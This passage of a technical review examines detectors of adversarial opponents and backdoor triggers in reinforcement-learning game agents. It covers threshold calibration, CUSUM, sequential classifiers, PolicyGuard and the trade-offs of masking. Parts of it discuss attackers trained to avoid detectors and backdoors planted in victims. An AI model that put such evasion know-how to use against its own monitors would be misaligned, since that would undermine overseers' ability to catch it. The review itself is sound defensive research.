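A detector that always raises an alarm, or never does, scores 50%. The table gives results at a nominal false alarm rate of 5% for an agent trained on Breakout, a bat-and-ball game. These results come from an earlier version of the paper. The version published in 2024 adds a conformal threshold and tests on classical control tasks and simulated driving.

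| Anomaly | Plain version | Robust version |
|---|---|---|
| Weak random noise | 51.6% | 63.2% |
| Stronger random noise | 63.3% | 88.5% |
| Weak gradient-made perturbation | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| Stronger gradient-made perturbation | 95.3% | 92.6% |
| Frames from Asterix | 50.4% | 90.6% |
| Frames from Space Invaders | 50.3% | 89.0% |

A gradient-based perturbation is a small change to the pixels that an attacker calculates from the network itself to disrupt its decision. The plain version of the detector catches these changes well but fails on images from an entirely different game. The perturbation is designed to push the network's internal features in a harmful direction, whereas a Space Invaders frame may contain little that a Breakout network has learned to respond to.

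The robust version detected foreign frames much better than the plain version in most games, but neither could detect Space Invaders frames shown to an agent trained on Asterix, where the plain version scored 49.4% and the robust version 46.4%. Individual results may also be unstable. For an agent trained on Fishing Derby and shown Tutankham frames, the robust version's accuracy is 62.0% in the main results but 88.5% in the appendix, under the same stated settings.

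The full covariance matrix contributed little to the success on gradient-made perturbations. For the stronger perturbation in Breakout, ordinary Euclidean distance scored 80.5%, and rescaling each feature by its standard deviation raised this to 94.8%. Using the full matrix, which also accounts for how the features vary together, added only half a percentage point.

The choice of threshold explains some of the failures. When an agent trained on Enduro, a racing game, received frames from Fishing Derby, the plain version's accuracy rose from 59% to 77% as the researchers raised the nominal false alarm rate from 1% to 10%. The score contained useful information that went unused at the stricter threshold. The same change did not help with Space Invaders frames in Breakout, where accuracy stayed between 50% and 51%.

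The accuracies also put an upper limit on the real false alarm rates. Since $D$ cannot exceed 1, $F$ cannot exceed $2(1-A)$. In Fishing Derby, the plain version reached 99.8% accuracy on one set of perturbations, so it flagged at most 0.4% of normal frames, although the nominal rate was 10%. Taking the smallest distance over the actions may explain part of this gap, and non-Gaussian features could explain the rest.

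The robust version probably erred in the other direction, raising too many false alarms. In Enduro, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, its accuracy was between 96.4% and 96.6% on gradient-made perturbations of three strengths and on frames from two other games. It probably detected nearly all of these anomalies, and almost all its errors were probably false alarms, on about 7% of normal frames. It models only the most compact part of the data, so normal frames outside that part can look too distant. Setting each threshold from held-out scores would have corrected both versions' errors and made the comparison between them fairer.

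Contaminated data also caused problems. In the appendix's results, the robust version scored 91.8% on Space Invaders frames in Breakout when fitted to clean data, 56.9% when such frames made up 1% of the data, and 43.2% when they made up 10%. On the stronger gradient-based perturbation, its accuracy was 91.4% both with clean data and at 10% contamination, while the plain version's fell from 95.1% to 82.3%.

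### From altered pixels to opponents

In the robot games, an opponent acting within the rules can influence the victim's observation only by moving its body, and every pose has to obey the simulated physics. An attacker who alters pixels can show the victim images that the game could never produce. An adversarial opponent's effect on the activations may therefore be smaller than a pixel attacker's, or closer to what benign opponents cause.

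The two attacks also optimise different things. A gradient-made perturbation disrupts the network's decision on one frame, so it is almost bound to change the features a lot. An adversarial policy is rewarded at the end of the game, so it could win through many small disturbances, none alarming alone, or through a few ordinary-looking moves at the right time. Single-frame tests don't cover such patterns. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that the best detectors of the time missed anomalies that were correlated over time.

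The normal half of the Atari test sets also came from the same game and agent as the data used to fit the detector. The test sets included no equivalent of an unfamiliar benign opponent, so even a perfect score would not show that a detector could distinguish an adversary from an unfamiliar benign opponent with an odd style.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025) claims that existing detection methods work only against attacks that manipulate the environment, but its experiments do not include a detector. The robot-game recordings give some reason to think this claim is too pessimistic, although they came without a threshold or error rates.

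### Calibrating on whole opponents

Calibration means setting a threshold so that the actual false alarm rate matches the intended one. If all the held-out games are against one goalkeeper, the ranking argument applies only to new games against that goalkeeper. Scores from games against another goalkeeper come from a different source, so they may not be equally likely to fall at every rank.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose the scores against each goalkeeper follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an engineer sets the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate against the first goalkeeper. A goalkeeper whose scores average 1 higher will trigger the alarm at 26% of timesteps, and one whose scores average 2 higher at 64%. Recording more games against the first goalkeeper would make the threshold more precise but would not change either of these rates.

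The remedy is to apply the ranking argument to opponents instead of timesteps. The engineer fits the density model to games against some benign opponents and sets aside $m$ others for calibration. For each of these, the engineer finds the threshold that would flag 5% of its timesteps, then adopts the highest of the $m$ thresholds. A new benign opponent will exceed the 5% rate only if its own threshold would have been higher than all the others. If it comes from the same population as the calibration opponents, and there are enough games against each to estimate its threshold accurately, the probability of this is

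$$\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

With 19 calibration opponents, the probability of a false alarm is 5%; with the two spare goalkeepers in Kick and Defend, it is one in three. You Shall Not Pass has only one zoo blocker, so this kind of calibration is impossible there without training more blockers.

The 5% is again an average. With 19 opponents, there is a 38% chance that more than 5% of the benign population would set off the alarm at the chosen threshold. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 59 opponents, the same number needed to establish a low false alarm rate in the previous section. Those opponents can't also serve as the final test, because the engineer has used them to choose the threshold.

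Whole opponents should be held out, not just some of their games. New games from an opponent the density model was fitted to will score as more normal than a stranger's, so a threshold set on them will be too low for strangers, even if no game appears in both sets.

Calibrating on varied opponents means missing some adversaries, because the most unusual benign opponent sets the threshold and an adversary raises an alarm only if it causes even more unusual activations. This could greatly reduce detection in Sumo Humans, where other normal opponents caused activations almost as unusual as the adversary did. Fitting the density model to a wider range of opponents might help by making ordinary variety less surprising. A larger calibration set would also keep a single eccentric opponent from determining the threshold. With 39 opponents, for example, the engineer could use the second-highest threshold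 and keep the same 5% probability.

An undetected adversary among the calibration opponents could do more damage than an eccentric opponent, because the engineer might raise the threshold until that adversary no longer triggered the alarm. This is a risk if the calibration games come from public play instead of a laboratory. A threshold calibrated on agents trained by self-play is also not guaranteed to work for human players. If the victim will face people, its calibration set needs to include them, with beginners and experts in roughly the proportions it will meet.

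## Gathering evidence over a whole game

A threshold that looks strict for one timestep can be far too loose for a game. Suppose a detector flags 5% of timesteps against normal opponents and raises an alarm at the first flag. If the timesteps were independent, the probability of a false alarm during a game of $T$ timesteps would be

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1-(1-0.05)^{T}.$$

In data from Caulfield Curley and colleagues, the median game against an adversarial goalkeeper lasted about 272 timesteps. If timesteps were independent, only about one game in a million of that length would have no false alarms. The median game against a normal goalkeeper was shorter, at about 171 timesteps, but only about one in 6,500 games of that length would have no false alarms.

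The detector still flags 13.6 timesteps in an average game of 272, but because real timesteps are strongly correlated, the flags come in runs and fall in fewer games. If correlation made the 272 timesteps equivalent to 50 independent tests, 92% of games would have a false alarm. If they were equivalent to only 10, the figure would be 40%. It would fall to 5% only if every timestep in a game always got the same result.

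The false alarm rate per game cannot exceed $T$ times the rate per timestep, however strongly the scores at different timesteps are correlated. An engineer could therefore guarantee a rate of at most 5% per game by choosing a threshold that falsely flags only one timestep in 5,440. But that threshold is hard to estimate, because in a recording of 20,000 timesteps it depends on the three or four highest scores, which may all come from one game.

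Calibrating on whole games is better. This means taking the highest score from each held-out normal game and setting the threshold near the top of those scores, which automatically accounts for correlation between scores in the same game. The held-out games need to be about as long as the ones the victim will play, since a longer game has more chances to produce a high score.

### Averaging and cumulative sums

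An alarm based on the single highest score ignores the evidence in the other scores, which matters if an adversary raises scores only slightly but does so throughout the game. Averaging recent scores uses more of that evidence. The detector in the earlier example has scores with a standard deviation of 1 that rise by 1.5 against an adversary. With a 5% false alarm rate, it flags 44% of adversarial timesteps. An average of 10 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.32, so with the same false alarm rate, the detector flags 99.9% of adversarial averages.

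Correlation reduces this gain. If each pair of scores in a game has correlation $\rho$, the average of $w$ scores has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar z) = \frac{1+(w-1)\rho}{w},$$

which never falls below $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$, an average of 10 scores would flag the adversary 65% of the time, and even an endless game would raise this only to 68%.

Averaging also makes the detector more likely to flag harmless differences. If an unfamiliar benign goalkeeper's scores average 0.5 higher than normal, a single-timestep threshold flags 13% of its timesteps. An average of 10 independent scores flags it 47% of the time, and an average of 100 flags it nearly always. More data gives stronger evidence that this opponent differs from the ones in the recordings, but not that it is adversarial. Calibrating on a range of benign opponents is therefore even more important for accumulated scores than for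 single ones.

A long averaging window is also slow to react if an opponent changes its behaviour partway through a game, because the window is still full of earlier, normal scores. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, needs no fixed window. It keeps a running total,

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + z_t - \mu - k), \qquad g_0 = 0,$$

and raises an alarm when $g_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Here $z_t$ is the score at timestep $t$, $\mu$ is the average score in normal play, and $k$ is a small allowance called the slack. In normal play, the slack pulls the total back towards zero. If the scores stay above $\mu + k$, the total climbs. Because the total cannot go below zero, a long spell of very ordinary play does not delay a later alarm.

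If the engineer knew the distribution of scores against adversaries, the best amount to add at each timestep would be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means $\mu$ and $\mu+\delta$, this is

$$\log\frac{p_A(z_t)}{p_B(z_t)} = \delta\left(z_t - \mu - \frac{\delta}{2}\right),$$

so the slack should be half the rise that the engineer expects. A density model of normal play says nothing about $\delta$, so the engineer has to guess it.

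Statisticians judge such tests by the average time until a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains that no test has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change, so Gary Lorden proposed minimising the worst-case delay. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), he showed that CUSUM approaches this minimum as false alarms become rare.

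The table shows the trade-off for the detector whose scores rise by 1.5, with a slack of 0.75. The figures are standard approximations for independent scores.

| Threshold $h$ | Average timesteps until a false alarm | Average delay in detecting the adversary | Chance of a false alarm in 272 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 450 | 4.7 | 45% |
| 4 | 2,050 | 6.0 | 12% |
| 5 | 9,200 | 7.3 | 3% |
| 6 | 41,000 | 8.7 | 0.7% |

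Raising the threshold by 1 makes false alarms about 4.5 times rarer and delays detection by only 1.3 timesteps. The trade-off is worse for faint changes because, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes, the delay is then longer. With a threshold of 4, a rise of 0.75 instead of 1.5 would take about 27 timesteps to detect. In an example in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), the alarm comes 60 samples after the change, and detecting the change sooner would have meant a false alarm at sample 112.

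With correlated scores, a run of high values in normal play can push the total over the threshold much sooner than the table suggests. Some versions of the test handle dependent data, but they require a model of the dependence. As before, the simpler remedy is to calibrate on whole games, using the highest total that each normal game reaches.

### Learning from labelled adversaries

Caulfield Curley and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a victim's activations over time reveal an adversary. They trained classifiers on games labelled as normal or adversarial. Unlike a density model of normal play, these classifiers could learn how the two kinds of game differ, but the defender needs examples of adversaries in advance.

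All the games were Kick and Defend. Three zoo kickers served as victims, and each played 500 games against each of three normal goalkeepers and each of three adversarial ones from Gleave and colleagues, for a total of 4,500 normal and 4,500 adversarial games. *Know Your Enemy* (2024), a two-page version of the study, reports the same headline figures, so it should not count as a replication.

Classifiers that saw one timestep of activations at a time did poorly. The best was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and scored 99.9% on the training data but only 71.1% on test data. A nearest-neighbour method scored 64.6% on test data, logistic regression 64.3%, and naive Bayes 56.8%. Even these scores may overstate how well the classifiers worked, because adversarial games averaged 296 timesteps and normal ones 184. If the data kept those proportions, a classifier that always answered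 "adversarial" would have scored 62%.

The researchers then gave whole games to a recurrent network with an LSTM layer of 100 units. Its accuracy on test games was 98.0% with activations and 98.4% with observations. The large improvement shows that a whole game contains much more evidence than any one timestep, but detecting an adversary after the game ends is too late to help the victim.

During play, the network receives all the timesteps so far and outputs a number between 0 (adversarial) and 1 (normal). The detector averages the last 35 outputs. It declares the opponent adversarial if the average falls below 0.05 and normal if it rises above 0.8, and otherwise it waits. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from which CUSUM descends, has the same structure. It updates a likelihood ratio with each observation and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower boundary (Aljaafari,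 Torr and colleagues, 2025, *DEEDEE*). Consecutive outputs are based on nearly the same data, so averaging 35 of them mainly smooths out brief swings and adds little new evidence.

On 250 recorded test games, this method identified 98.4% of adversarial games from activations and reached no decision on the rest. It correctly classified 96.7% of normal games and misclassified one as adversarial. Three of the five undecided games lasted under 40 timesteps, which left little time for 35 outputs.

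The choice of upper threshold affected both speed and accuracy. The next table counts verdicts in the 250 games.

| Average needed to declare "normal" | Correct by 20% of the game | Correct by 40% | Correct by 60% | Correct by the end | Wrong by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 163 | 208 | 239 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 109 | 166 | 244 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 86 | 118 | 194 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.8, the detector had correctly judged 54 more games by the 40% mark, but it also made several more errors by declaring adversaries normal too early.

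On average, the detector identified an adversary after 35.9% of the game and a normal goalkeeper after 64.2%. Games against adversaries are longer, so at the median game lengths both percentages come to roughly 100 timesteps. This suggests that adversarial goalkeepers can be detected well before the typical game ends, early enough to help in many games. But detection is slow compared with the delays in the CUSUM table, so the signal must be weaker at each timestep, or more correlated between timesteps, than in that example.

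### Results in live play

Caulfield Curley and colleagues then built the detector into the kickers and played another 4,500 games against each type of goalkeeper. They used new thresholds, 0.05 and 0.9 for activations and 0.15 and 0.95 for observations.

| Input | Goalkeeper | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Adversarial | 92.4% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Activations | Normal | 95.3% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
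| Observations | Adversarial | 90.4% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Observations | Normal | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9% |

The activation version therefore had a per-game detection rate of 92.4% and a per-game false alarm rate of 2.6%. It detected slightly more adversaries than the observation version, which had no false alarms. These results give no reason to prefer activations when exact observations are available.

After an alarm, the kicker masked the goalkeeper by replacing its observed position with its position at the start of the game. The kickers' average win rate against adversaries rose from 55.3% to 72.5% when the detector used activations, and to 72.1% when it used observations. In the worst of the nine pairings of kicker and adversary, the win rate rose from 24.8% without the defence to 63.2% with the activation version. Masking can lower their win rate against normal opponents, as the next section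 discusses.

The improvement combines the effects of detection and masking. A comparison with a kicker that masked from the first timestep of every adversarial game would show how many losses the delay in detection caused. If the always-masked kicker won 75% of its games, for example, faster detection would add few wins.

The researchers also tested which entries of the observation helped identify adversaries. They shuffled one entry at a time within each game and measured the change in accuracy. No single entry changed accuracy by much more than one percentage point, so the evidence must be spread over many entries. Knee, abdomen and shoulder rotations were among the most important. The shoulder is interesting because normal goalkeepers mostly block with their legs.

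### What the classifier may have learned

The same six goalkeepers appeared in training and in live play, so the classifier may only have learned to recognise them. The existing recordings could be used to check this by training the classifier on two adversaries and two normal goalkeepers, then testing it on the remaining one of each. Three adversaries from one training method would still be a small sample, but a large drop in accuracy would show that the 98% came mostly from recognising particular goalkeepers.

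The live results suggest that the detector worked even when the adversary had trained against a different kicker from the one it faced. In those six pairings, it must have caught at least 89% of games, even if it caught every game in the other three. It probably detected the adversarial style of play whether or not that style was working. This is useful for identifying attackers, but less useful for predicting harm.

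When the researchers retrained the network on normal, adversarial and random goalkeepers, it still separated normal play accurately from the other two. But with activations as input, it was only 68% accurate at telling random from adversarial play. The version given observations also struggled, though less. This result is more worrying than the similar log-likelihoods in the density model, because here the network had whole games and labelled examples of both kinds. It probably relied in good part on general signs of strange play to identify adversaries.

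The detector could also have used game length as a shortcut. After 272 timesteps, half of the adversarial games are still going but fewer than half of the normal ones are, and a recurrent network can learn to count timesteps. Length cannot explain most of the result, since games of both kinds ranged from 1 to 500 timesteps and the live detector often decided after about 100. But the researchers did not report the accuracy of a classifier given only the number of timesteps elapsed, which would have measured the effect directly.

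None of the adversaries had trained to avoid detection, so the detection rates may not hold for an attacker who knows about the detector.

### Detecting changes in observations

Several newer detectors also gather evidence over time, but from observations or actions instead of a neural network's activations. Their published tests do not include adversarial policies trained to exploit a fixed victim. They are relevant here mainly for what they show about sequential detection.

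DEXTER, which Nasvytis and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the last 10 observations. For each entry of the observation, it computes hundreds of statistics, such as peaks, averages and correlations between successive values. An isolation forest then scores how unusual these statistics are. The forest is a set of random decision trees that repeatedly split the data, and an unusual point takes only a few splits to separate from the rest. DEXTER averages the scores over all entries.

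Nasvytis and colleagues tested DEXTER on simple control tasks, mostly by changing the pattern of the noise but not its strength. In the simplest test, noise that had been independent at each timestep became correlated with its previous value. DEXTER reached an AUROC of 0.89, while a detector that predicts the next observation and measures its error scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. With CUSUM added, DEXTER took about 20 timesteps to raise an alarm, while the prediction-error detector did not raise one in the 200 timesteps available.

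The ranking reversed when the change was large and sudden. Across five severe changes to the physics of a pole-balancing task, the prediction-error detector with CUSUM responded within three timesteps on average, while DEXTER with CUSUM took between 50 and 200. An adversary could resemble either case, depending on whether it disrupts the victim in a few decisive moments or gradually over the game.

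Nasvytis and colleagues record the highest running total in each normal game and set the CUSUM threshold at a value that 1% of these totals exceed. This calibrates the false alarm rate per game, as it should. However, the published procedure lets the total go below zero during calibration but not during detection. The detection total can therefore climb higher, and for a long run of independent scores, the real false alarm rate would be about 2%. The procedure also has no slack, so a threshold set on short games would give too many false alarms in long ones.

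DEEDEE, which Aljaafari and colleagues published in October 2025, replaces DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two: the average of each observation entry over the window, and the similarity between that entry's latest value and its earlier ones. On tests with correlated noise, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 of 24 settings, with values between 0.70 and 0.96. It trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER.

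An engineer could run DEXTER or DEEDEE on activations by treating each unit as a series. Both methods score each series on its own, though, so they could miss unusual combinations of units. The density models of Gleave and colleagues fitted better when they included relationships between units, which suggests that ignoring those relationships would lose useful information.

### How the kind of anomaly matters

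*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly. It used one agent in LunarLander, a game with no opponent in which the agent has to land a spacecraft safely. The detectors read the spacecraft's state and, in some cases, the agent's actions.

The researchers compared each anomalous score with a score from the same timestep of a normal game, which removes the timing bias described in the previous section. For each anomaly, the table gives the detector with the highest AUROC. The false alarm rate is per timestep, at a threshold that catches 95% of anomalous timesteps. The delay uses the detector's own alarm threshold and cannot exceed 334 timesteps.

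| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection | Delay in timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensors dropping to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density model | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Stuck engine control | Density model | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
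| Altered physics | Transition model | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Gradually altered physics | Transition model | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed readings | Transition model | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Physics altered for one action only | Transition model | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action. It had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but was the slowest to raise an alarm, with an average delay of 272 timesteps. Mittag and colleagues set its alarm threshold at the highest score from held-out normal play. The model's scores separated anomalies from normal play well but seldom reached that threshold.

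Of these anomalies, delayed readings are most like the earlier example of a runner swerving around an absent blocker, because each reading is normal in itself but arrives too late. Even the transition model did badly on them.

CUSUM had an average AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing, which is surprising for a method with such strong theory behind it. One likely reason is that the scores were not steady even in normal games. When Mittag and colleagues compared late timesteps of normal games with early ones, the late ones usually had higher CUSUM scores (AUROC 0.637). A running total adds up any normal trend along with the anomaly. A victim's activations may also trend as a runner approaches the line or a kicker reaches the ball, so the reference value $\mu$ should probably depend on the stage of the game.

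### Backdoors in the same robot games

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) comes closest to the robot games in this report, but it addresses a different attack. The attacker plants a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, in the victim before it is deployed. An opponent later triggers the backdoor by making certain movements, and the victim starts to fail.

PolicyGuard uses the victim's observations and actions, not its activations. A recurrent network summarises the game so far, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, scores each timestep. The uncertainty is high when the play is unlike the 20,000 normal games used for fitting. Since the network takes a complete game as input, PolicyGuard fills in the rest of an unfinished game with endings from recorded games and combines the resulting scores.

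For backdoors learned in training, the AUROC was 0.896 in You Shall Not Pass and 0.881 in Sumo Humans. In two races called Run to Goal, it was 0.895 with humanoids and 0.766 with ants. In two games, Guo and Huang also tested attackers who knew about the detector. These attackers could not keep the backdoor effective, preserve the victim's normal skill and avoid detection all at once.

These results are encouraging because a confused victim's actions may also look unlike its normal play. But the backdoors made victims fail as soon as possible, so the detector may have been responding to the failure itself. An AUROC for individual timesteps does not show whether the detector raised the alarm early enough to help. The test also compared backdoored play only with normal play, not with play against unfamiliar benign opponents.

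*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) describes an earlier detector that uses only the victim's actions. It learns how often each action follows each other action in normal play and compares this with the current game. The tests covered three Atari games, with attacks that altered the images the agent saw rather than attacks by opponents. The detector was less reliable in Freeway, where attacks changed as few as 20% to 30% of actions in some games. It also needs a small set of possible actions, which the robots do not have.

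### Predicting another agent's actions

A detector can also watch the other player directly, by predicting its actions and checking whether it takes them. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this for teams of agents that share a goal. Each agent has a recurrent network that reads the agent's own observations and predicts what a teammate will do. The score over the last $w$ timesteps is

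$$c_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t} \log\frac{p_l(a_l)}{\max_a p_l(a)},$$

where $a_l$ is the teammate's action and $p_l$ the predicted probability. The score is 0 if the teammate always takes the most likely action, and it falls when the teammate does something that the network thought unlikely. Dividing by the highest probability means that a surprising action counts for less when the network had no strong expectation.

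The attacker in this study controlled a teammate instead of an opponent. When the attacker chose the teammate's actions, the AUROC was 1.00 in two StarCraft scenarios and 0.98 in both a hunting game and a food-gathering game. In the larger StarCraft scenario, detection took under 10 timesteps on average, with almost no false alarms. Shorter windows slowed detection because they required a stricter threshold.

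Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers to avoid the detector. These attackers generally had to do less damage to escape notice. The exception was in the food-gathering game, where one attacker did as much damage as an unrestricted one, yet the detector caught it only about 20% of the time.

A teammate is supposed to follow a known policy, so any departure from it is suspicious. But an opponent can play however it likes, so in Kick and Defend the same method would flag any goalkeeper that moved differently from those in its training data, even a harmless one.

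Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, use action predictions to work out which of several known policies another agent is following. For each policy, their method keeps a running error $E$ that works much like CUSUM:

$$E \leftarrow \min\bigl(h,\; \max(0,\; E + 1 - p(a) - d)\bigr).$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the observed action, and $d$ is an allowance for ordinary randomness, set between the average error of an agent that follows the policy and that of an agent that picks actions at random. For example, if a policy takes its most likely action with probability 0.8 and each of four others with probability 0.05, the average error is 0.35 for an agent that follows it and 0.8 for a random agent. With $d = 0.395$, the running error falls by 0.045 per timestep on average if the agent follows the policy and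 rises by 0.405 if it acts at random. Setting $d$ closer to 0.35 detects a change sooner but causes more false alarms.

In the experiment, two predators had to catch two prey, and one predator switched targets every 100 timesteps without telling the other. The predator that used the detector earned an average reward of 90.0, compared with 60.1 for one trained without it. Both of its partner's policies were known in advance, and neither was adversarial. If an opponent used a policy outside the library, every running error might reach its limit, and the method would still choose the closest match. A designer could treat all the errors reaching their limits as a warning that the opponent is unknown, but Mridul and colleagues did not test this.

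## What a false alarm costs

A false alarm does no harm until something responds to it. If the victim starts ignoring a normal opponent, it may lose a game it would have won, whereas an extra log entry does almost no harm. How accurate the detector must be therefore depends on the response it triggers.

The best-measured response is masking, which hides the opponent's real position from the victim.

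### Masking in You Shall Not Pass

Gleave and colleagues introduced masking to find out how the attack works, not as a response to an alarm. Their masked runner saw the blocker in a typical starting position throughout every game. The table gives the runner's win rates, each measured over 1,000 games.

| Blocker | Runner that sees the blocker | Masked runner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 14% | 99% | +85 points |
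| Normal | 53% | 22% | −31 points |

Masking works so well here because this adversary wins without touching the runner. Against a normal blocker, masking hurts the runner, which cannot dodge what it cannot see. Gleave compared this to rock-paper-scissors because the best version of the runner depends on which blocker it meets.

*Defending against adversarial policies*, a write-up of a later project on the same game, reports similar cycles among retrained runners and blockers. It concludes that a defender has to decide how much each opponent matters, and it gives each opponent a weight between 0 and 1. For an alarm that triggers masking, the natural weights are the shares of games played against adversarial and benign opponents.

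### The break-even share of adversaries

Let $p$ be the share of games in which the opponent is adversarial, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, with both rates counted per game. Masking after an alarm gains 85 points in a share $pt$ of all games and loses 31 points in a share $(1-p)f$. It pays if

$$85\,p\,t > 31\,(1-p)\,f, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{f}{t}\times\frac{31}{85}.$$

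In live play, the activation classifier of Caulfield Curley and colleagues had a detection rate of 92.4% and a false alarm rate of 2.6%. These rates make the right-hand side 0.0103, so masking after an alarm has a net benefit if more than about 1% of games are against adversaries. Masking in every game, where $f = t = 1$, has a net benefit only if that share exceeds 26.7%. The detector is therefore very useful if adversaries are uncommon but not extremely rare. Permanent masking would outperform it only if adversaries made up more than 82% of opponents, because the detector misses some of them.

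The 2.6% comes from games against goalkeepers the classifier had trained on. Unfamiliar benign opponents could raise far more false alarms, since their play may also look strange. Suppose that they make up a tenth of benign opponents and that the detector flags 90% of them. The overall false alarm rate is then

$$f = 0.9 \times 0.026 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.113,$$

and the break-even share of adversaries rises to about 4%. The unfamiliar tenth causes nearly four fifths of the false alarms.

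Both examples combine error rates from Kick and Defend with win rates from You Shall Not Pass, because neither team measured all the needed rates in one game. They also assume that the alarm goes off at the start of the game, and that masking lowers the agent's win rate as much against an unfamiliar opponent as against the normal blocker. The drop might be much smaller against a clumsy beginner. Sampling error in the win rates matters less, because it leaves the first break-even share between about 0.9% and 1.2%.

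### When most alarms are false

If adversaries are rare, most alarms can be false even when the detector seldom makes a mistake. If 1% of 10,000 games were adversarial, the detector would raise about 92 true alarms in those 100 games and 257 false ones in the other 9,900. Only 26% of its alarms would be true.

Masking can still pay under these conditions, because a true alarm gains more than a false alarm loses. In You Shall Not Pass, masking breaks even when the share of true alarms is

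$$\frac{31}{31+85} = 26.7\%.$$

When 1% of opponents are adversaries, the detector falls just short of this. The next table shows how the result changes with the mix of opponents, using the same error rates and win rates.

| Adversaries | Unfamiliar share of benign opponents | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Net change in wins per 10,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
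| 1% | None | 92 | 257 | 26% | −1 |
| 2% | None | 185 | 255 | 42% | +78 |
| 1% | A tenth | 92 | 1,123 | 8% | −269 |
| 5% | A tenth | 462 | 1,077 | 30% | +59 |

In the last row, 70% of the alarms are false, but the runner still wins more games by responding to them. An operator who judged the detector only by how often its alarms were right might switch it off too soon.

### Masking in the other games

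Safe RL Team found a similar trade-off when it repeated the masking experiment in You Shall Not Pass. In its results table, masking raised the runner's win rate against the adversary from 30.1% to 99.4% and lowered it against the normal blocker from 48.9% to 25.1%. The write-up's text gives a larger drop, from 50.9% to 19.3%. Masking would break even when about 26% or 31% of alarms were true, depending on which figures are right. Both values are close to the original result.

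Masking did much worse in the team's other games. The table averages its results in Kick and Defend over all pairings of kicker and goalkeeper.

| Goalkeeper | Win rate of kickers that see the goalkeeper | Win rate of masked kickers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 29% | 19% |
| Normal | 43% | 14% |
| Random | 59% | 24% |
| Motionless | 54% | 1% |

Here masking lowered the kickers' win rate even against adversaries, so responding to a true alarm would usually have done harm. The same happened in both sumo games. In Sumo Humans, the victims' average win rate against adversaries fell from 43% to 12%.

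The team blames the fact that these games give the opponent's position relative to the victim. If the mask holds that value fixed while the kicker walks forward, the goalkeeper appears to back away at the same speed. According to the team, Gleave and colleagues avoided this by updating the relative position as the victim moved, which kept the imaginary opponent in one place. Safe RL Team considered such updating implausible when the environment is a black box. But a robot that tracks its own position could easily do the calculation, so an engineer building a defence would have little reason to use the cruder mask.

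The figures for masked kickers are also erratic. A masked kicker cannot see the goalkeeper, so it should do about equally well against a random and a motionless one, unless the goalkeeper gets in the way of the ball or the kicker. Yet one masked kicker won 41% of games against the random goalkeeper and 0.5% against the motionless one. The team says it kept the masked value static "throughout the run". If "the run" means all the games of a pairing, each figure could depend heavily on a single starting position. The text also gives masked win rates below 4% against every model, but the table lists values as high as 58.8%. The replication is good evidence that a badly designed mask harms play, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

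### Is it harmless to flag a random opponent?

Caulfield Curley and colleagues argue that it does not matter if their classifier mistakes a random opponent for an adversary, because the victim will ignore the opponent and probably win anyway. The replication supports this in You Shall Not Pass, where the runner beat the random blocker in 98.4% of games without masking and 98.8% with it.

However, Caulfield Curley and colleagues worked on Kick and Defend, where the replication had the opposite result. Masking lowered all three kickers' win rates against the random goalkeeper, from 62% to 41%, from 45% to 13% and from 68% to 18%. If masking always had this effect, flagging a random goalkeeper would lower the kicker's win rate by about 35 points, slightly more than the drop from flagging the normal blocker in You Shall Not Pass.

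This does not quite refute the claim, because the two teams' masks seem to have worked differently. Masking helped against adversaries in Caulfield Curley and colleagues' experiments, but the replication's masked kickers did worse. Flagging a random goalkeeper may well be harmless if the mask is good. The researchers could have checked this by playing masked kickers against the random goalkeeper they had already used to test the classifier.

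Even a favourable result would not establish how harmful it is to flag an unfamiliar opponent who plays well. A kicker can safely ignore a goalkeeper that flails at random, but it still has to respond to one that dives towards the ball in an unusual way.

### The unmeasured cost against normal goalkeepers

Caulfield Curley and colleagues report win rates after masking only for games against adversaries. They counted the classifier's false alarms against normal goalkeepers, but not how many wins the agent lost because of them.

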